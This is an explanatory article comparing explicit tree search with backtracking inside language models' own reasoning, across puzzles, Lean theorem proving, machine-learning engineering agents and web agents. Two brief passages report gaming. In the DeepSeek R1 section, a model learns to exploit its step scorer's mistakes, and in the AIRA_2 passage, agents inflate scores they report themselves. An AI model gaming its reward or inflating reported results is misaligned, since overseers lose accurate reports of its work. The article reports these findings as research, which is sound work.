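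The short attempts did better than the long search at every budget on Countdown, but the long search did better on hard 9×9 Sudokus with only about 20 of the 81 squares filled in.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the Countdown result. The first is that the backtracking model had learned the flaws of the program it copied, and it made the most mistakes on the same games as that program. Making the model larger didn't help, because it was already close to the 57% that the program achieved. The second reason is that the model wrote down steps it could have done without writing. When the researchers cut one step from the end of each search record, a new model trained on the shortened records did about as well as the one that sampled short answers.

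They attribute the different result on Sudoku mainly to depth. A Countdown game has three steps, so starting again wastes little. In a Sudoku with sixty empty squares, a fresh attempt has to get all the correct squares right again, while a search that goes back a few steps keeps them. The Sudoku program also solved about 98% of its boards, so it was a much better example to copy.

Long texts also require more computation per token, because the model must process each new token against all the earlier ones. The total for this part of the work grows with the square of the length, so four chains, each a quarter as long, together need only a quarter as much.

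Reinforcement learning then changed the results on Countdown. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. After training on the same games, the backtracking model's score rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from. The other model got better at solving a game in one attempt, but its samples became so similar that taking more of them added little. These models were tiny, with 17 million parameters on Countdown, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a large model would perform. But the results suggest that written-out searches work better as a starting point for reinforcement learning than as a finished method.

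### How reasoning models learned to go back

Reasoning models learned to backtrack mostly through reinforcement learning, without a search program to imitate. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains the training method that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to a problem in mathematics or programming. A checker compares the answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model also gets a reward for following the required format, but the reasoning itself isn't scored.

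Even so, this training produced a model that explains its steps, detects mistakes and goes back to correct them. This is probably because chains in which the model corrects its errors end in a right answer more often, so the training reinforces error correction along with right answers.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried to supervise the reasoning more closely, and their report on R1 lists these attempts as failures. One used a process reward model, which scores individual steps. They found that the steps in general reasoning have no clear boundaries and are hard to check. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer took more resources.

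The other attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, like the Go program AlphaZero. The researchers divided answers into smaller parts, used a trained judge to guide the search, and trained both the model and the judge on the answers it found. But text offers far more continuations at each point than a board game does, and when they capped that number, the search tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The judge was also hard to train, and a poor judge led to poor training data.

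This negative result applies to using tree search for training. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that search with a good judge could still improve answers after training. But their difficulties with the judge also arise in outer search, and a reward based only on final answers avoids them wherever a checker exists.

Rewarding right answers can only strengthen habits that a model already shows now and then. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training two small models of similar size on Countdown, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The Qwen model improved much more. The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. The Qwen model already did some of this beforehand, while the Llama model rarely did. After a little practice on examples that contained these habits,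 the Llama model improved about as much as the Qwen model. This happened even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the habits mattered rather than the correctness of the examples.

### How thorough is the search?

A search program can keep a list of every state it has visited, but a reasoning model has only its own text as a record, and in 2025 these models often made poor use of it. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives an example from the Game of 24 with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, went back and forth between the same two ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, but eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2).

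They describe eight kinds of failure, including skipping some of the possibilities, backtracking to the wrong state, and giving a conclusion that doesn't match the reasoning above it. To show how skipping affects long problems, they imagine a tree with two branches at every fork and several solutions at the same depth. The chance of finding a solution follows almost the same formula as for a judge that wrongly prunes good states, because the search loses a branch whether the model forgets it or a judge rejects it. With 20 solutions on separate paths and a 10% chance of skipping a branch, the model succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at depth 10, 62% at depth 30 and 11% at depth 50. The model would therefore look almost perfect on a test made up of short problems, and the test would not reveal the decline at greater depths.

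Lu and colleagues tested six models by having them list every distinct ordering of a set of items that included duplicates. All six, including OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew. The share fell sooner for the smaller models.

This task requires a complete search, but most problems don't. A solver who needs one proof or one working program has good reason to skip unpromising branches, and no search of a large problem could be complete anyway. The repeated attempts are better evidence of a weakness, since they use tokens and can't help. Outer search can also repeat attempts, and the original Tree of Thoughts code could fill three of its five places with the same position.

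Going back also explains only part of reasoning models' advantage. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares them with ordinary models on six sets of questions. On tasks that require step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often, though on a set of visual puzzles they still recovered only 23% of the time. On two other sets, both kinds of model recovered about equally often, and the reasoning models did better because they made fewer logical mistakes to begin with. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate.

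A model can also switch answers without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal numbers, with no text between question and answer. In 32% of cases, one such model settled on an answer for at least three steps and then switched to another that became final. These cases were more often correct than the rest, although only 52% of the switches led to the right answer. If models do more of their searching this way, an outer program will have no written steps to judge or prune.

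### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known criticism of inner search is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves.

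On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though most had plenty of tokens left.

The written reasoning showed a similar pattern. On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it reached the correct solution late, after many wrong attempts. On large puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong attempt and never reached a correct solution.

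*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, too many to fit in a reply, and some models wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen had several models write a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, nearly all the programs were correct. The trial was small, and it is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had surely seen.

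The output limit can't explain the collapse by itself. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle usually came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen's other objection was right. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and scored the models as failing them. They have since dropped those puzzles, but note that the models already failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves.

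Newer models soon did better there. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble with three pairs, and with a boat for four it reliably took 100 pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. This result is especially informative about search because the model struggled when few branches led to a solution, yet solved a much longer puzzle when many did.

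The Tower of Hanoi hardly tests search, because the standard procedure fixes every move. Giving the models that procedure in the prompt didn't help them, which suggests that they had trouble carrying it out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reduced how much Gemini had to write at once by having it produce a few moves at a time, but it still had trouble at around eight disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the failures to small errors that add up. Its version of the puzzle uses ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a model can't recite a memorised solution, and asks only for the first moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves rose, following a curve that the paper derives from accumulating errors. A constant error rate per move wouldn't fully explain the failures. If the first error typically came around move 40, a model would finish the 31 moves for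 five disks only about 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished them, so errors must become more frequent as the puzzle grows. Random sampling isn't the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when Shojaee and colleagues turned it off.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the Apple results are evidence against the whole approach, but acknowledges that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. People would normally use paper or a computer for such a task, and current models can run code.

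Tests from 2026 still find a limit when models have to write everything out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine adjustable puzzles and models as recent as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the Tower of Hanoi, it links a sharp collapse in performance to solutions longer than a model can keep track of. *LEAD* (2026) explicitly treats the puzzle as a test of execution. It gives the model the best strategy in the prompt and separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the result.

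Neither paper is much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Models have improved quickly on tasks that do require search. Their scores on very hard Sudokus, for example, jumped between April and October 2026. GPT-6 Astra still failed some of these Sudokus, so hard constraint puzzles remain a weakness, though a much smaller one than in April.

### Effort settings, subagents and added trees

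Current models let the user choose how much search to allow within the chain of reasoning. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each, as Raschka describes. A higher setting makes the model reason longer before it answers. The setting controls the amount of reasoning only roughly, unlike the fixed rounds of Tree of Thoughts, and the model determines when to branch, what to check and when to stop.

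The highest setting, Ultra, also brings back an outer program, which runs four subagents (copies of the model that work at the same time). Raschka expects Ultra to score about the same as the next setting down, because the subagents mainly speed up the work. The subagents amount to a search if each attempts the whole problem and a judge picks the best result, a method called best-of-four. They don't if each takes a different part of the job, because then no branch competes with another.

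Adding agents can also make performance worse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns on the Tower of Hanoi, and the pair began to struggle at four disks, well before a single copy did. They rarely broke the rules, but they often got stuck moving the same disks back and forth.

Extra reasoning also doesn't ensure that a model divides its effort well between new ideas and old ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a player has to figure out by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found opposite faults in the two models, both from spring 2026. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory too early and stuck to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one environment it noted that objects were mirrored, then suggested that the game might be Tetris,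 Frogger or Pong. In tree-search terms, Opus 4.7 went too deep and GPT-5.5 too wide. Scores have risen a great deal since. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

An outer tree could in principle correct both faults by pursuing a few theories at once and dropping those that fail. The evidence on adding one to a reasoning model is mixed. Wider beams made DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B less accurate, and Monte Carlo tree search improved Qwen3-32B very little over plain beam search. Xu and colleagues' width-limited tree beat best-of-n with Qwen3-14B, but only in a comparison that left out the judge's tokens.

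All of these are open-weight models well behind the current best. A fairer test would give a frontier model the same total token budget with and without a tree, including the judge's tokens, and use problems the model usually fails to solve in a single chain. The crossword championship came close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra on its own was faster there than the outer program that included it.

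## Long tasks whose branches can be tested: proofs, programs and experiments

Proofs and programs can take far more steps than a puzzle, but a search program can test their branches by running a proof checker or the code itself, without relying on a language model's evaluation. Tree of Thoughts had no such test on the crosswords. In their survey, Wei and colleagues find tree search most effective on tasks with such tests, with typical gains of 10% to 40% over a model's single most probable answer. That baseline is weak, though, since repeated sampling with the same test would also beat a single answer.

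### One step in a proof assistant

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. People and models can write a Lean proof as a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or displays the known facts and the goals still to prove. In a tree search, each tactic is a thought, and the displayed facts and goals are the state.

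Suppose the task is to prove "q and p" from "p and q". Lean displays one known fact, "p and q", labelled h, and one goal, "q and p". A model might propose these four tactics.

| Tactic | Lean's response | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| `exact h` | Error, because h has the parts in the wrong order | The branch ends |
| `constructor` | Two new goals, q and p | A new state |
| `exfalso` | One new goal, "false" | A new state, but a dead end |
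| `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | No goals left | The proof is complete |

The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with a contradiction. This is legal, and useful when the known facts contradict each other, but here they don't, so no proof can follow. It is the same kind of mistake as 2 + 3 = 5 in the puzzle of making 13. Lean can prune illegal steps without risk of losing a proof, but the program needs another way to choose among the legal ones.

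Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, make that choice without a judge. Their program keeps every legal state in a queue and always extends the one with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(s_L) = \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the proposer gave to tactic $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $L$ is the number of tactics so far, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This is called best-first search. It backtracks whenever an older state in the queue has the best score.

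The setting $\alpha$ determines how much the search favours short proofs. With $\alpha$ at 0, a path of two tactics, each with a probability of 20%, scores −3.2, while a path of ten tactics, each with a probability of 50%, scores −6.9, so the program extends the short path. With $\alpha$ at 1, the scores become averages per tactic, −1.6 and −0.7, so the program extends the long path instead.

Most of the work went into the proposer, a model with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, the program searched for proofs of statements from a collection of about 900,000, and the model learned from the proofs the search found. Xin and colleagues also trained the model to avoid tactics that had caused errors in Lean. Between two of the rounds, the average length of the proofs rose from 10.2 to 16.7 tactics.

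The finished system proved 72.95% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, and beat the leading provers of early 2025. The score is cumulative, which presumably means a problem counted as solved if any of many runs proved it. Xin and colleagues conclude that theorem proving may not need Monte Carlo tree search or a trained judge. Their result shows that a simple rule can be competitive, but it doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the provers also differed in their training.

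### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, uses Monte Carlo tree search and estimates how promising each proof state is, both of which BFS-Prover omits. A trained network makes these estimates and proposes tactics in Lean (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). When a tactic splits a goal in two, as `constructor` did above, both parts need a proof. The program starts with the part that has the worse estimate, so that it wastes no effort on the easier part if the harder one turns out to be hopeless.

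In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. AlphaProof's success rates on a larger set of olympiad problems show how much it gained from extra computation. (A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.)

| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
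|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Search and extra training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Search and extra training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The search in the second row uses 360 times as much computation as in the first. The score rises 23 points in number theory but only two in combinatorics, although Lean checks every step equally well in both. The proposer may rarely suggest the constructions that combinatorics problems need, in which case a longer search mostly tries more of the wrong tactics. The last two rows add training on variants of the problem, which improves the proposer and the judge during the attempt. The table doesn't compare the tree with sampling complete proofs using the same amount of computation, so it can't show how much the branching contributed.

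### A tree of whole programs

In machine-learning engineering, the usual task is to write a program that learns from data and makes accurate predictions. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats this task as a tree search in which every state is a complete Python script and every thought is an edit to one. The goal is therefore to find the best script anywhere in the tree, not a path to a finished answer.

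AIDE scores a script by running it and measuring its predictions on validation data (examples set aside for comparing versions). It then chooses the next step by a fixed rule.

1. If it has fewer initial scripts than planned, the model drafts a new one from scratch.
2. If a script has crashed and the limit on repairs allows another try, the model gets the error message and repairs the script.
3. Otherwise, the model makes one change to the best script so far, such as adding a new way of preparing the data.

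Unlike the prompts in Tree of Thoughts, AIDE's also include a summary of earlier attempts and their scores.

MLE-bench tests such agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where entrants try to build the most accurate model. An agent wins a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough in the competition. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands, the better of two rival agents. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised AIDE's rate to 16.9%. Switching models therefore roughly doubled the medal rate, as did switching from OpenHands to AIDE.

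### The search rule or the edits?

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested which part of AIDE mattered by separately changing its search rule and its editing operations, which are the prompts for drafting, repairing and improving a script. The tests used 22 of the MLE-bench competitions. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and most runs used DeepSeek-R1.

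AIDE follows a greedy rule: it always improves the best script. They first kept AIDE's operations but replaced this rule with Monte Carlo tree search. The medal rate hardly changed, however much weight they gave to exploring neglected branches, and an evolutionary search did no better.

Then they changed the operations. The new prompts called for simple ideas at first and more complex ones once a script had several variants. When improving a script, the model received notes only on other edits to the same script, to encourage variety. When repairing one, it received the full history of repairs so it wouldn't undo an earlier fix. The prompts also encouraged longer reasoning.

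With the greedy rule, the new operations raised the medal rate by nearly six points, from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to Monte Carlo tree search then added one or two points, bringing the rate to about 47%. Some of the gain from the new operations may come from extra computation, because their prompts roughly doubled the amount of text the model wrote.

The computing set-up made a larger difference than either. AIDE with o1-preview originally won medals in 35.2% of attempts on these competitions, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran their own version in a new environment.

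These results resemble the swap experiment on the Game of 24, where replacing the proposer mattered much more than replacing the judge. A search rule can only choose among the scripts the model writes.

*FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many edits brought an improvement, while tree and evolutionary searches did better where improvements were rare. An agent that began greedily and explored more widely once progress stalled beat all six. More varied solutions were not significantly associated with a better final result, so variety alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

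AIDE is no longer competitive. In *MARS* (2026), it won medals in 17.8% of attempts with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while the best newer agent on the official leaderboard, ML-Master 2.0, reached 42.2%. The two agents used different models, so better search may not explain the whole gap.

### When the guiding score misleads

Running a script gives an exact score on the validation data, but the medal depends on held-out test data, so the validation score can only estimate whether the script will earn a medal.

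Searching longer makes this worse. Suppose a search has written 100 equally good scripts, and each validation score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top script will look about $2.5\sigma$ better than it is. With 1,000 scripts, it will look about $3.2\sigma$ better. The program returns the script with the luckiest score, and it may have spent much of its time improving scripts that scored well only by luck.

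Toledo and colleagues found this pattern in AIDE. Over 24 hours, its validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and fell slightly. To measure the loss, they let the agents use the test scores, which a real competitor couldn't do. Using those scores only to pick the final script from the finished tree raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, more than the gain from the new operations and the new search rule combined.

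Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search did not benefit further from also using test scores during the search. They had already produced better scripts than the ones they returned, just as the crossword program found some correct grids but did not return them. The misleading scores hurt the greedy agents more because they also affected which scripts those agents improved.

If the rules allow several entries, a partial remedy is to submit the three scripts with the best validation scores and count the best result, which added about 10 points. *AIRA_2* (2026) traces the gap to two causes. The search uses the same validation data to improve scripts and to choose the final one, and agents that report their own scores can find ways to inflate them. Separate data for the final choice would address the first, and a scoring program that the agent can't modify would address the second.

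### Rewriting scientific software

The clearest comparison between tree search and repeated sampling comes from scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a state is again a complete program. A language model rewrites the program, and ERA runs the new version and records its score on a task such as forecasting hospital admissions.

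ERA can extend any program in the tree at any time. It picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

$$R(u) + \frac{c}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

Here $R(u)$ is the rank of program $u$ by score, $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree, and $V(u)$ counts $u$ and all the versions descended from it. $N$ is the sum of these counts over the whole tree, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Using ranks lets the rule work the same way on tasks with very different scoring scales.

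Suppose the tree has 100 programs, $N$ is 400 and $c$ is 1. A program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.10, and one with eight descendants gets 0.02. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the difference equals about eight places in the ranking. ERA therefore mostly works on good programs but moves to less explored ones when a line of edits stops producing improvements, and unlike beam search, it never discards a version.

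Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with best-of-n on a flu-forecasting task, where lower error is better, and on a biology task called batch integration, where higher scores are better. Batch integration removes differences between laboratories from measurements of single cells.

| Model | Flu, best-of-n | Flu, ERA | Cells, best-of-n | Cells, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | 0.631 | 0.655 |
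| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | 0.613 | 0.633 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 0.650 | 0.658 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 0.674 | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | 0.646 | 0.664 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Results typically varied from run to run by about 1 on the flu task and 0.01 on the cell task, so both of Claude's gains and GPT-5's loss could be due to chance, but the other seven gains look real. ERA wrote 128 programs per run, while best-of-n apparently wrote 1,000, which would make the result more impressive.

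However, these are the same validation scores that guided the search. A method that repeatedly edits its best programs has more chances to fit quirks in the validation data than one that writes each program separately, so some of the advantage might disappear on new data.

ERA's main results are more convincing in this respect because they come from separate data. On a public benchmark for batch integration, 40 of the 87 methods ERA produced beat every published entry. In a retrospective test on COVID-19 hospital admissions, its forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams.

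Better proposals mattered here too. The best batch-integration program started from a summary of a published method. At attempt 429, ERA combined it with a second published method, which proved crucial to the result. Aygün and colleagues also had a model write instructions for combining pairs of methods, and 24 of the 55 combinations beat both of the methods they combined. They expect tree search to matter less on any given task as models improve, and GPT-5's result on the cell task may be an early sign.

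### A population in place of a tree

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, also has a language model rewrite programs and tests the results, but it keeps a population of programs instead of a tree like ERA's. The evolutionary agent that Toledo and colleagues tested shows the basic idea. It picks programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and has the model improve one or combine two. The new programs then replace the weakest ones.

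Evolutionary search can easily combine ideas from different lines of work, which an ordinary tree does not allow because each program has only one parent. But a population of fixed size permanently loses its weakest programs, including any that were one change away from being useful. On MLE-bench, Toledo and colleagues' evolutionary agent also beat AIDE once it had the new editing operations, so how candidates are stored may matter less than the quality of the edits.

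Formal proofs can evolve in the same way. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus keeps a population of incomplete Lean proofs. Several agents edit them and call AlphaProof to prove individual parts, while other agents rate the unfinished proofs to decide which to continue. Lean does the final check. With this explicit search, AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

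### The mathematical results of 2026

The most famous results of 2026 are much harder to credit to explicit search. In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, it announced that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, attributes this result to OpenAI's "internal LLM". OpenAI's public collection, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites, contains manuscripts and Lean proofs "produced by an OpenAI model".

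Neither description includes a search procedure. The model may have written one very long chain of reasoning, or OpenAI may have sampled thousands of chains, run a tree search or used a team of agents. The finished proofs don't show which, because a proof in Lean contains only the steps that worked. Without more detail about the method, the results are not evidence for or against Tree of Thoughts.

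More is known about some smaller results, which seem to have come from long reasoning. Liam Price solved Erdős problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly, according to Physics World. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many advances came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training.

In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) reports that since late July, models have been able to solve some difficult research problems from a single request, which typically includes "Don't give up" and "Keep trying" and asks for a Lean proof of the result. The user doesn't supply a tree or a way to judge partial solutions. The model searches within its own reasoning, and Lean checks the final answer. However, a single request can start several agents behind the scenes, as it does at the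 highest setting of GPT-5.6, so an outer program may be running even if the user can't see one.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes that most of the models' famous results are examples or counterexamples, such as the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. He suspects that the models succeed because certain ways of finding examples suit a system that knows a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, and he doubts that the logical form of the problems explains their success. Experts often notice that the approach in a solution was not especially new, and that a suitable specialist with the right hint could have found it.

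If that is right, the models are better at proposing many reasonable attempts than at pruning them. Gowers says they still lack a mathematician's "nose" for whether an approach is making progress. In his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often wrote that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was no obvious progress. He expects people to keep an advantage longest on problems with deep search trees with many branches, where even a fast computer must prune heavily.

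Gowers's account fits the evidence from theorem proving and machine learning, where good proposals and a reliable final test helped more than an elaborate search rule. But it remains an informed guess, because he is describing mathematical discovery as a search tree and doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI's software builds one. He expects the models to improve quickly, and suggests that training could penalise them for exploring too many dead ends.

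Thore Graepel, one of the creators of the Go program AlphaGo, argues that explicit search is what language models lack. His main example, recounted in 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), is a famous move from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The network that proposed moves gave it a probability of about one in ten thousand, but AlphaGo played it because the search found that the move led to a better position. A best-first prover that ranks states by the proposer's probabilities would put such a move near the end of its queue.

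The example shows that a tree with a good judge can select a step that the proposer rates as very unlikely. But AlphaGo had fixed rules, a clear winner at the end of each game and a judge trained for that one game. Research mathematics has an equally clear test for a finished proof but, so far, a much less reliable one for a promising start. The results of 2026 show that models can solve major problems anyway, so Graepel's argument supports adding search better than it supports a limit on what models can do without it.

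## Long tasks that act on websites and software

A search program can copy a proof or a Python script, change the copy and keep the original. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, such as clicks and commands, and reads the results. Its actions change the website or software itself, so returning to an earlier state may take a long time or be impossible.

### What it costs to go back

In the Game of 24, a state is a few lines of text. To backtrack, the program sends the model an earlier version of that text, which takes no more compute than any other call. On a website, the state also includes what the agent has typed and what the site has stored on its server, such as the contents of a shopping basket, and the agent can see only part of it.

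*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to the comparison list on a copy of an online shop. Without search, the agent added the first item and returned to the homepage, but didn't find the second. With search, it tried other ways to continue until it found the second item.

Here is how one wrong branch might go. The products are invented.

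| Action | Comparison list afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Add Sunny peaches | Sunny peaches |
| 2. Open a page of similar products | Sunny peaches |
| 3. Add Orchard pears | Sunny peaches, Orchard pears (wrong brand) |
| Reset the shop | Empty |
| 4. Repeat action 1 | Sunny peaches |
| 5. Search for "Sunny pears" | Sunny peaches |
| 6. Add Sunny pears | Sunny peaches, Sunny pears |

The browser's back button would leave the pears on the shop's list after action 3, so the program resets the whole shop and repeats the actions that led to the state it needs to return to. In total, it uses six actions and a reset for a task that needs three actions.

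If a reset takes time $R$ and each action takes time $a$, returning to a state at depth $d$ takes

$$R + da$$

Returning 20 times to states three actions deep means repeating 60 actions. At a depth of 200, a single return means repeating 200 actions, so this method requires the most repetition on the tasks where early mistakes are most likely.

An agent shopping for a customer on a live site can't return the site to an earlier state. It could remove an item from the cart with another click, but some actions have no direct undo. Cancelling an order takes a new request, which the shop may refuse, and apologizing for a message doesn't retract it.

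### Real observations in the tree

Tree of Thoughts had GPT-4 judge each state from text the model had written itself. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a method based on Monte Carlo tree search that also gives the model the results of real actions. From a chosen state, the model typically proposes five actions and the program carries them out. Each new state includes the response, such as a page of search results, which the model sees before scoring the state. If an attempt fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and later prompts include it, whereas Tree of Thoughts had no way to pass such lessons between branches.

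One test was WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description. The score measures how many of the requested features the item has.

| Method, with GPT-3.5 | Average score | Fully correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53.8 | 28% |
| Best of 30 attempts | 59.1 | 32% |
| Repeated attempts with notes | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS | 75.9 | 38% |
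| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The test used only 50 descriptions, so the six-point lead over best-of-30 in the last column amounts to three purchases and could be luck. The higher average score is better evidence that the search helped.

LATS gained more on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It answered 63 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 32 for a single attempt and 42 for the best of 250 attempts. Tree of Thoughts did worse when the model could look things up (39%) than when it relied on memory (55%), so adding real actions to a tree doesn't always help. All the methods also received feedback from the test environment on whether each answer was correct, which a user couldn't give.

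On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 92.7%. Repeated attempts with notes but without a tree search reached 91.0%, only about three problems fewer.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the program can return to earlier states. In WebShop, a simulated shop, each attempt ends with a purchase, and the search uses how well the item fits the request to guide later attempts. In a real shop, the program couldn't undo a purchase by returning to an earlier state, so with a budget of 30 attempts it might place 30 orders to find one good product.

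### Tree search on working copies of websites

Koh and colleagues tested tree search on two larger collections of tasks, WebArena and VisualWebArena. Both use working copies of shops, forums and other sites, hosted on the researchers' own servers so the sites can be reset.

Before each move, the program samples 20 suggested actions from the model and branches on the five most common. GPT-4o scores screenshots of the resulting pages, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on track and 0 otherwise. The program averages 20 of these scores and extends the state with the highest average. It looks at most five actions ahead and examines up to 20 states before committing to the best one found.

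| | VisualWebArena (910 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 26.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with search | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| People | 89% | 78% |

These agents could take only five actions per task. Allowing GPT-4o 30 actions without search raised its VisualWebArena score only to 19.8%, so taking more steps along a single path helped less than comparing paths.

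On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the success rate rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with a search budget of five states and 37.0% with a budget of 20. The success rate from choosing the best of several complete attempts levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Searching five states used about as much computation as making five complete attempts, and the success rates differed only slightly.

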